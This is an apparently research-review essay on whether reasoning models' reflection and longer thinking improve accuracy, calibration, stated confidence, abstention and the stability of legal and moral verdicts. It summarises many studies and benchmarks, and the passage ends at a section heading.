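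More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens, though the token counts that Kang and colleagues list for each benchmark imply a slightly lower range of about 15% to 41%. Reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) similarly reports that about 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier reasoning.

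The table averages Kang and colleagues' results over the eight models. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students, and Math500 is the easiest of the five sets.

| Benchmark | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Answers stated per trace | Share of tokens after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 3.4 | 20% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 3.7 | 22% |
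| Olympiad Bench | 69.1 | 75.1 | 4.8 | 31% |
| AMC | 88.4 | 89.0 | 4.6 | 32% |
| Math500 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 5.6 | 47% |

Models restated their answer more often on easier problems, and Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. This holds for the number of reflections and their share of the trace, but the models wrote more reflection in total on the harder AIME problems, about 2,700 tokens per problem compared with 2,100 on Math500. Each check on an easy problem is short, probably because a short solution takes little text to repeat.

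### Few corrections, but few errors to correct

Reflection may be more useful than the tiny share of corrective reflections suggests. On Math500, DeepSeek-R1-0528 stated an answer 6.3 times per trace, which comes to about 2,670 reflections over 500 problems. The number of correct answers rose from 476 to 492. That net gain of 16 equals only 0.6% of the reflections, but it cut the model's 24 errors by two-thirds.

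Some of those 16 may not be real corrections. If the extractor misreads a first answer but reads the final one properly, the result looks like a correction. The extractor's 6% error rate is higher than the 4.8% of first answers marked wrong here. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that checking after the first answer fixed only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and all five fixes were changes of format. The benchmark results also fit this explanation. Reflection added little on AIME, where answers are whole numbers and hard to misread, and added most on Olympiad Bench, where many answers are longer expressions.

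A more direct test is to stop the model early. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's thinking as soon as an answer appeared. The output was 29.9% shorter, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means a quarter more errors. They then added a second small model, which predicted from the question alone whether more reflection would be useful. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points, but the output was then only 24.5% shorter.

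Stopping early lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 4.2 points, even though Qwen3-8B's first answers there were only 0.4 points less accurate than its final ones. The detector probably stopped some traces before the model had reached an answer. Both methods therefore seem likely to overestimate the value of reflection, and 3 to 4 points is probably near the upper limit of its benefit for this model.

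### What models learn from traces full of reflection

Kang and colleagues investigated why training on long, reflective traces improves models so much if reflection rarely changes an answer. They took traces that stated the right answer more than six times and made six versions of each, cutting the first version at the first statement of the answer, the second at the second, and so on. They then trained two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, on each version. Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered about half as many problems as the set with the least (3,405 against 6,754).

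Models trained on the traces cut at the sixth answer wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem than those trained on the traces cut at the first, and their accuracy was 4.05 points higher. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later reflection for only 0.3. When the traces came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-8B, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later reflection for 1.15.

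Training on examples of successful correction didn't teach Llama and Qwen models to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues varied, from none to all, the share of training problems whose trace included a wrong answer that the model later fixed. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 5% and 6% for Llama and around 4% for Qwen. They also compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. The accuracy of first answers rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.3 and 0.1 points.

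Kang and colleagues suggest that a reflective trace shows several routes to the same solution, which gives the model more to learn from. Models may also learn to check their work earlier, during the steps that lead to the first answer.

### Checking before the first answer

Reasoning models do a lot of early checking. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,260 traces on AIME problems, hard science questions and debating topics into about 248,000 steps, and used language models to label how each step related to earlier ones. Reasoning models checked a recent step 19.1 times per trace and a complete answer 6.1 times. When a check led the model to replace a step, the old step was already right 64% of the time and the new one was right 84% of the time, so replacing steps improved accuracy on average.

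Kang and colleagues' figures don't include these small repairs, because they start from the first complete answer. The two sets of results are compatible, since models seem to catch errors while they work and then find little more when they review the whole solution.

The clearest evidence that reasoning helps comes from comparing models' answers with and without it. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made reasoning models answer immediately, 64 times per question, and took the most common answer. DeepSeek-R1 got 3.3% of AIME 2024 problems right this way and 76.7% after reasoning normally. On a set of logic questions, its accuracy rose from 29.4% to 54.0%. Normal reasoning includes any reflection after the model's first answer, but Kang and colleagues found that this reflection added less than a percentage point on AIME 2024, so it can't explain much of the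 73-point difference.

Thinking helps much less when a model could have answered at once. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicted a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the trace. On the exam questions of MMLU, these predictions were accurate almost from the start, well before the text gave any sign of the answer. On the much harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, they became accurate only gradually. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that models typically settle on their final answer after a single pivotal step, and that stopping there can shorten the trace by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. So even some of the text before the first written answer comes after the model has, in effect, decided.

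### Which habits go with right answers

Training makes some reasoning habits more common, but these are not necessarily the useful ones. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, collected 15,282 traces from 15 small open models on six benchmarks, three of them with images. GPT-4o marked each trace for nine behaviours. For each behaviour, Nyandwi and colleagues calculated what they call lift:

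lift = share of answers right when the behaviour is present − share right when it is absent

They then compared reasoning models with ordinary models, mostly from the same families. Here are four of the behaviours, with the lift for text-only models:

| Behaviour | How common in reasoning models | How common in ordinary models | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 |
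| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 |
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 |
| Certainty that fits the strength of the reasoning | about the same in both | about the same in both | +79.6 |

The last figure is hard to interpret. GPT-4o had the correct answer while it was labelling, and it may have been more likely to call a model's certainty justified when the model's answer was correct. Lift also measures only correlation. Models express more doubt on hard questions, and they get more of those questions wrong whether or not doubt does any harm.

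Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared traces for the same problem, to remove the effect of difficulty. For the reasoning version of the model, traces with a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than traces without one. Expressing doubt made no difference. Among all the traces in which GPT-4o found a failure, such as an invalid inference, those with a self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often.

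This does not necessarily contradict Kang and colleagues, because the label covers corrections anywhere in the trace, including those made before the first answer. Correction seems to help when there is a mistake to correct, and larger models may make fewer mistakes. In one family of models that read images, the gain from self-correction fell from 30 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 points at 32 billion.

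Larger changes of direction have worse results. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million traces for "aha" moments, in which a model drops its approach and tries another. The models, which had at most 8 billion parameters, did this in about 6.3% of traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and those traces were usually less accurate than the rest. When a model had been uncertain, asking it again with an added instruction to reconsider improved accuracy by 8.41 points on 500 mathematics problems, though part of that gain could come from having a second attempt.

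### What sets off reflection, and what it misses

Dang and colleagues found that a gap between a model's first impression and the answer it reaches by reasoning can trigger reflection. This is a less useful trigger than a sign of error in the reasoning. They treated the model's immediate answers as its first impression. In the half of the questions where the gap was larger, traces were 21% to 43% longer. In their finer breakdown, the models took about equally long to reach a first answer in their reasoning whatever the size of the gap, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the extra text. Since first impressions are mostly wrong on hard problems, a model that reflects because of one is often doubting a better answer.

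Two experiments support a causal link. In the first, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the model's context once it had stated an answer, so that it could no longer react to the question afresh. The text after that point shrank by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by less than a point on two letter-counting tests and rose on the three harder sets, though the largest rise, 10 points on AIME 2025, amounts to only three problems. In the second, they trained the model on statements that gave answers to particular questions. Traces on those questions were longer than a control's when the statements were false (455 tokens against 356) and shorter when they were true (412 against 601).

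A wrong first impression explains why models reflect unnecessarily, but not why they miss real mistakes. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 into traces on school mathematics problems. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output) rarely pointed out the slip. They carried it through to a wrong conclusion, but then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. The same happened with newly written problems, so the models weren't just remembering published answers.

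The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. On the unaltered problems, under 2% of traces reached a wrong conclusion and then gave the right answer. Wrong conclusions were uncommon, so a fairer measure is the share of them that the model recovered from. That share was between 5% and 11% for the four models tested, still far below the rate at which they recovered from inserted mistakes.

This is probably because an inserted error conflicts with what the model would have calculated, whereas its own mistakes often contain nothing it would calculate differently. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), 67.1% of failed traces contained no false equation. In those traces, the model had misread the question or chosen the wrong plan, then done the arithmetic correctly. A detector that looked for false equations distinguished correct traces from incorrect ones only moderately well (AUROC 0.741).

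Phan and colleagues also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanied these silent recoveries. Strengthening it made the models about 5 points better at finding errors in worked solutions, and weakening it made them worse. The gains on ordinary benchmarks were mostly small. The researchers suggest that errors on AIME often come from missing knowledge.

### Judgements outside mathematics

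A mathematics problem has one right answer, and solving it a second way gives a fairly independent check. Many judgements have no single right answer and no comparable check. The mathematics results show that a model can write pages of fluent checking without changing its answer, so visible reflection is poor evidence that the answer was really tested. They can't show how often a model would change an essay grade or a moral verdict, or whether the change would be an improvement. There is also little evidence on the leading commercial models, because the studies that examined traces in most detail used open models.

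The benefits of thinking vary even among tasks with answer keys. In Nyandwi and colleagues' study, reasoning models reached the right answer after a detected failure more than twice as often as ordinary models on mathematics (40.8% against 17.8%). On LogiQA2, a test of logical argument, they recovered from these failures less than half as often as ordinary models (11.1% against 24.5%), and their overall accuracy was lower (54.1% against 58.4%). The ordinary models took more shortcuts on LogiQA2, and these often led to the right answer.

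In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a task with clear rules but no single answer, which was to write trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and one right answer, and it couldn't copy the existing test. Three model judges checked each question, and the eight models then reflected on their failures and tried again.

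The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% when the models retried only the questions that had failed. These second attempts succeeded 27% of the time, barely better than the 23% for first attempts. Simply asking for replacements for the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection. When a second attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule as the first in 85.4% of cases, compared with the 74.7% expected if the failures had been unrelated. For example, o4-mini copied a well-known riddle about lily pads after reasoning that it wasn't in the test, and copied it again after reflecting.

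The models were prompted to reflect after an outside verdict that the question had failed, so this is closer to self-critique than to the reflection a reasoning model does unprompted. Still, training in reasoning gave no visible advantage, since the five reasoning models and the three others both improved by about 22 points on average.

When a trace rests on outdated information, reasoning afresh can work much better than checking the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-14B was given HotpotQA questions with new evidence that contradicted a trace based on old evidence. When told to verify the trace, the model still followed it 73.6% of the time. When it reasoned afresh from the new evidence, with the old trace labelled as notes that might be wrong, it followed the new evidence 86.6% of the time and the trace 4.4%.

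## Longer thinking and stated confidence

Most checks in a reasoning trace leave the answer unchanged, but they could still be useful if they affect how sure the model says it is. A model that gets 120 litres by two different methods has reason to be more confident, and one that considers three plausible answers has reason to be less confident. Users could then concentrate on checking the answers the model says it is less sure of.

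Three studies from 2025 reached seemingly conflicting results on whether longer thinking makes a model's stated confidence more accurate, mostly because they measured different things. In the first, reasoning models stated their confidence more accurately than ordinary models did. In the second, a larger thinking budget made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overconfident. In the third, deeper reasoning made two models more confident in their wrong answers.

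### Confidence in the model's own answers

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. All the models had about 32 billion parameters. Each model reasoned to an answer, assessed its confidence and then chose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

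Two of the sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain factual questions. They are the most informative because thinking barely improves accuracy on them, so better confidence can't be explained by better answers alone. The table shows three of the pairs, with the ordinary model first. Lower ECE means better calibration, and higher AUROC means better discrimination.

| Model | TriviaQA: right (%) | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: right (%) | ECE | AUROC |
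|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 81.4 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5 | 71.8 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 71.5 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2 | 0.288 | 0.743 |

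GLM-Z1 got 7 points fewer right than GLM-4 on NonambigQA, yet its confidence was better on both measures.

Part of the improvement came from using more of the confidence scale. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of its answers. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its ratings more widely but rarely went below 55%. That is too high for NonambigQA, where about half of its answers were wrong.

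Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on every measure in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. The exact count is doubtful. Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures on every test, so one set of results was probably copied by mistake. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was also slightly worse than Qwen2.5's on one of the mathematics sets (0.105 against 0.094), which should lower the count to 32. Neither problem affects the factual results in the table.

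### Which parts of the thinking help

To see how confidence develops, Yoon and colleagues cut each trace at eleven points, from beginning to end, and prompted the model for an answer and a confidence level at each. The reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as the trace went on, while the ordinary models showed no consistent improvement. In one trace, R1-Distill-Qwen was asked to name the Athenian reformer who set up the Council of 500. It gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, at every point. Its confidence rose when it produced a supporting fact, fell when it raised Pericles as a possibility and rose again when it ruled him out.

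They also removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and had the model state its confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA, where accuracy stayed between 70% and 73% throughout:

| What the model had to go on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| No phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
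| No reasoning at all | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the trace hurt calibration most. For this edit, GPT-4.1 kept only the text that supported the final answer, so the model read a one-sided case for the answer it had already chosen. In the published example, the edit also removed phrases of doubt, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of losing those phrases from the effect of losing the alternatives and backtracking. The result still suggests that rejected alternatives contain information about how far to trust the answer.

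Removing only the phrases of doubt made calibration worse but discrimination better. The model's stated confidence was then almost always 95% or 65%. This was too high overall, but the answers at 95% were usually right and those at 65% usually weren't. This version would be more useful than the well-calibrated original to someone who only wants to know which answers to check.

Yoon and colleagues also added three traces from the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen to the prompts of three non-reasoning models, and both calibration and discrimination improved in every model. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.338 to 0.126 and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715.

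The baseline makes these gains look larger because it asked for the answer and the confidence in two separate steps. GLM-4 did better in the main test, which asked for both in a single request (ECE 0.246, AUROC 0.643). Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA was 0.696 with the examples, lower than the 0.720 it achieved with a single request and no examples. The test also didn't include a comparison with three examples of ordinary reasoning, so some of the benefit might come from seeing any worked examples at all. GLM-4's improvement is still large against either baseline.

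Yoon and colleagues forced the model to continue reasoning by adding "Wait," to the end of its trace. The longer traces did not consistently make its confidence more accurate.

### Guessing how confident experts are

In the second study, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to guess how confident climate scientists were in 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports. The IPCC labels many of its statements with a confidence level, usually low, medium, high or very high, and the researchers hid these labels from the models. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

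Lacombe and colleagues turned the four levels into scores from 0 to 3 and called a model overconfident if its average score was higher than the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence rose from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. They found the same pattern with classifications from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which grades substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. On these, overconfidence rose from 15.6% with no thinking to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

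On the climate statements, the model matched 41.7% of the experts' labels without thinking. Its accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a thinking budget somewhere between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The first rise amounts to 10 of the 300 statements and could easily be chance. The fall amounts to 28 statements, which is harder to attribute to chance, but comparing the best and worst of many budgets exaggerates the difference.

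Lacombe and colleagues suggest that the model reasons too much and ends up with bad justifications. The reasoning may instead have been cut short, since a budget of a few hundred tokens can run out mid-argument and accuracy recovered once the budget passed 8,192 tokens. Reasoning also doesn't always produce overconfidence on this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the reasoning models without web search, overestimated the experts' confidence by only 0.07 of a level on average, compared with 0.28 for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

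This measure captures how strong a model rates the evidence for a scientific claim, which matters to anyone who asks a chatbot how settled a question is. It has little to do with how well the model can predict its own errors. If the experts marked a statement "medium" and the model answers "high", Lacombe and colleagues count that as overconfidence, even if the model would have given its answer only a 40% chance of being right. They never asked models for that probability.

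### What web search adds

Web search had the largest effect in Lacombe and colleagues' study, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3% and Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. They conclude that access to evidence limits models on this task more than reasoning does.

A simpler possible explanation is that the model found the labels online and copied them. Lacombe and colleagues built the test from sentences in IPCC reports that ended with a label in brackets, such as "(high confidence)", and removed the label. The reports are public, so a search for the statement may find the original sentence with its label. The researchers describe no test in which they blocked the reports or recorded which pages the model had read.

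The jump to 89.3% is also easier to explain if the model found the labels than if it weighed the research behind each statement and reached the panel's verdict. A small model trained on thousands of these labelled statements scored only 53.7%, and Lacombe and colleagues suspect that even climate scientists might not do well.

The evidence for search is better in tests where no page contains the answer in the required form. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark of three-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 gave false information in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. On research questions, search cut the error rate for references from 38.6% to 7%, and the share of claims not supported by the cited source from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search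 therefore helps a lot, but a model can still misreport a real source it has found.

### Confidence in wrong answers

In the third study, *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to answer questions from five sets and rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. Stated confidence was typically above 85% on the harder sets, even for wrong answers. The researchers then varied the reasoning depth (low, medium and high) of two of the models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

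On average, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On the hard science questions of GPQA, going from low to high reasoning depth raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose only a little, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did.

A shortcut helps to explain both results. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is just the difference between two averages:

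ECE = average confidence − share right

If confidence had stayed the same, the 10.8-point rise in accuracy on GPQA would have lowered ECE by 10.8 points. ECE fell by only 5.5 points, so average confidence must have risen by about 5 points. Deeper reasoning therefore seems to have made the models more confident on both sets. Their accuracy rose more than their confidence on GPQA, but not on SimpleQA.

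Mei and colleagues found that, on questions a model got wrong at every reasoning depth, going from low to high reasoning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Because all the answers to these questions were wrong, ECE equals the model's average confidence, so the increases mean that both models became more confident in wrong answers.

This can happen even if confidence is becoming more informative. Suppose deeper reasoning raises a model's average confidence from 75% to 82% on its wrong answers and from 80% to 95% on its right ones. ECE on the wrong answers worsens by 7 points, but the confidence gap between right and wrong answers grows from 5 points to 13, which would probably make them easier to tell apart. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether discrimination improved or got worse.

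The finding still matters for anyone who uses a model's stated confidence without adjusting it. People are less likely to check a wrong answer given with 95% confidence than the same answer given with 80%, and longer reasoning seems to raise the stated confidence of some wrong answers.

### How far the studies really disagree

Lacombe and colleagues measured a different quantity from Yoon and colleagues and Mei and colleagues, so their result is compatible with either of the others. The other two studies both measured the model's confidence in its own answers, so their disagreement needs more explanation.

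Yoon and colleagues mainly compared models that think at length with models that don't, whereas Mei and colleagues compared more thinking with less in models that already think. Early thinking may make confidence informative by bringing up alternatives, while later thinking may mostly add confidence. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that forcing longer traces produced no reliable gain.

How models are asked to state their confidence also matters. Yoon and colleagues' main results use ten labelled levels, while Mei and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100. When Yoon and colleagues repeated their factual tests with plain numbers, calibration got worse for nearly every model. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model now had a higher ECE than its ordinary counterpart in three of four pairs. Two of those differences were tiny, but GLM's was larger (0.306 against 0.217). With plain numbers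 and hard factual questions, Yoon and colleagues' results look a lot like Mei and colleagues' results on SimpleQA.

Discrimination improved much more consistently. When models stated their confidence as plain numbers, the reasoning model had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons (four pairs of models on two question sets). On NonambigQA, for example, AUROC rose from 0.647 for EXAONE-3.5 to 0.796 for EXAONE-Deep. Thinking seems to improve the ranking of answers fairly dependably, while its effect on the stated confidence levels depends on the scale used and the difficulty of the questions. This evidence comes from open models with about 32 billion parameters, and Yoon and colleagues found larger calibration gains in larger models.

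### Asking a model to examine its own confidence

A developer could also ask the model to think specifically about its confidence. In a second experiment, Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model the reasoning trace from the first attempt and asked it how likely the original answer was to be right. The copy could not change the answer.

A neutral request slightly raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) over three hard question sets. An explicit instruction to look for flaws in the reasoning trace lowered it, especially on SimpleQA. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The share of Claude's answers with a confidence of 90% to 95% nearly doubled.

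An instruction to find flaws could lower ECE without helping the model recognise its errors. If a model is overconfident, reducing every confidence by 10 points improves calibration, even if the flaws it found were imaginary. Consistent with this, the strictest request, which also hid the original confidence, reduced ECE on SimpleQA, where the models were far too confident, but slightly raised it on StrategyQA, an easier set with less overconfidence to remove. Measuring discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, would settle the question, because subtracting the same amount from every confidence leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

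### Asking for several weighted estimates

Another way to get a model to express uncertainty is to ask it for several estimates, with a weight for how likely each one is to be correct. Jhang tested this in a November 2026 preprint, using problems whose exact answers can be calculated from the numbers given.

Some problems ask for a probability given new evidence. For instance, if 1% of people have a disease and a test flags 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't, a person it flags has an 8.3% chance of having the disease. Others ask for the average across two groups, and each is worded in two ways. If 60% of students are in a class where half pass and the other 40% are in a class where 30% pass, 42% pass overall. The answer should be the same if the question gives the failure rates instead.

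The table shows the average error over four models, in percentage points. The last row is the difference between a model's answers to the two wordings, which should be zero.

| | One direct answer | Step-by-step arithmetic | Several estimates | Several weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Two groups | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between wordings | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

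Asking for weights raised all three errors by 2.05 to 3.88 points compared with asking for several estimates alone. When Jhang compared the weighted and plain averages of the same estimates from the weighted replies, the errors differed by only 0.05 to 0.07 points. The harm therefore comes from the estimates a model writes when it has to supply weights, not from how the weights combine them. Jhang didn't establish why asking for weights makes the estimates worse.

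Weighted estimates beat a direct answer on the two-group problems, but mostly because of one model, Gemma-4-26B, whose error fell by 31.5 points. For the other three models, weighted estimates were on average 2.8 points worse than a direct answer.

The weights a model gives its estimates are sometimes useful. In a small development test with stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error on new-evidence problems was 0.88 points with its own weights and 5.89 when Jhang weighted the same estimates equally. Sonnet may have worked out one answer correctly, given it most of the weight, and made up the other estimates because the format required them.

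The same format had opposite effects on two other models. Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one answer raised the error of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 10.7 points but lowered Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. Asking for a range of estimates can apparently make a model doubt something it has been told is true.

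Step-by-step arithmetic beat every other format in the table. Yoon and colleagues' experiment with edited traces was consistent with this, since removing the model's assessment of its own confidence mattered much less than removing its work on the question. But Jhang's problems can be solved by arithmetic, unlike an election forecast or a guess at a forgotten date.

Jhang also tested a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at a low and a high reasoning setting. The model estimated how likely an outcome was, then learned that it had happened and tried to reconstruct the estimate it would have made without knowing. People usually guess too high on this task. The model's reconstructions were on average 1.9 points below its real estimates at the low setting and 4.0 points below at the high setting. More reasoning seems to have made it overcorrect slightly more, although the effect was small at both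 settings.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026 by an independent testing firm, measures how often models do this when they don't know a fact. Its questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The firm calls its main measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

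hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The benchmark's overall score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, so a guess is worthwhile only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the original version, it argued that tests without a penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. All but three models were then more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one on the benchmark's difficult questions.

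The best models now do far better, but they still differ widely in how often they guess. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. At maximum effort, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026).

A model that answers fewer questions correctly can still be more reliable when it does answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but an overall score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it didn't get right. Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Leaving aside partly right answers, Carbon's answers would be right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1.

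A model's tendency to guess can change much faster than its knowledge. In September 2026, on the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra later had a rate of 59%, but the new version of the test left out questions that had become too easy, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have become more likely to guess.

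A low rate on its own also doesn't prove good judgement, since a useless model that declined every question would score 0%. In Artificial Analysis' earlier results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined almost everything it couldn't answer.

More thinking seems to do little for this kind of judgement. In the same earlier results, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 overall at high effort and 43 at the next higher setting. The Decoder reports that reasoning generally reduced false claims on HalluHard, but more reasoning didn't necessarily reduce them further. Models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, and so had more chances to be wrong.

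## Moral and legal verdicts, where no answer key exists

Researchers can calculate accuracy, calibration and correction rates only if they know which answers are right. There is no answer key for whether a man was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of tea, or for which side should win an appeal that divided the judges. Researchers can instead change something that should make no difference and check whether the model's verdict stays the same. They can reword the facts, ask for the explanation before the verdict, or swap the order of the two sides' arguments.

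### What a flip proves

Even when the right answers are unknown, they may have to satisfy a known rule (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, 2023). For example, two descriptions of the same dispute should get the same verdict, and adding crimes to a defendant's record shouldn't make bail more likely, though it sometimes did in the paper's tests of GPT-3.5. If a model's answers break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

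Inconsistent verdicts set a minimum error rate. If rewording cases without changing their substance flips 20% of a model's verdicts, at least one verdict in each flipped pair is wrong, so the average error rate across the two wordings is at least 10%. The flip rate doesn't set a maximum, because a model can give the same wrong verdict every time.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, show that a model can be more stable without being more correct. They took 500 questions from US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, and asked three models each question 20 times with randomness set as low as possible. Claude 3.5 gave different verdicts across runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Although Claude was the most stable, it agreed with the court only 52.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o.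 These rulings are a weak answer key, since one judge dissented in each case.

The minimum error rate assumes that each case has one right verdict, which may not be true of hard legal questions. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis; the model had just weighed the arguments differently each time. If both verdicts are defensible, a flip isn't an error, but it is still a reason not to rely on the verdict, because the losing side might have won if someone had asked again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed from the bench after he settled a child custody dispute with a coin toss.

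Philosophers have debated how much instability is too much in people's moral judgements. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that this depends on how often wording or order changes a judgement, so showing that they have some effect isn't enough. In one of her examples, people rated a lie told to a friend and the same lie told to a stranger. Lying to the friend was judged worse by 88% of people when the stranger came first and by 66% when the friend came first. She concludes that a person's judgement had a 22% chance of depending on the order.

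The 22% is a minimum, because two people whose judgements change in opposite directions cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups can't measure these effects accurately, and they gave the different versions to the same people. This is easier with a language model, which can judge both versions without remembering the first.

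### Dilemmas from an online forum

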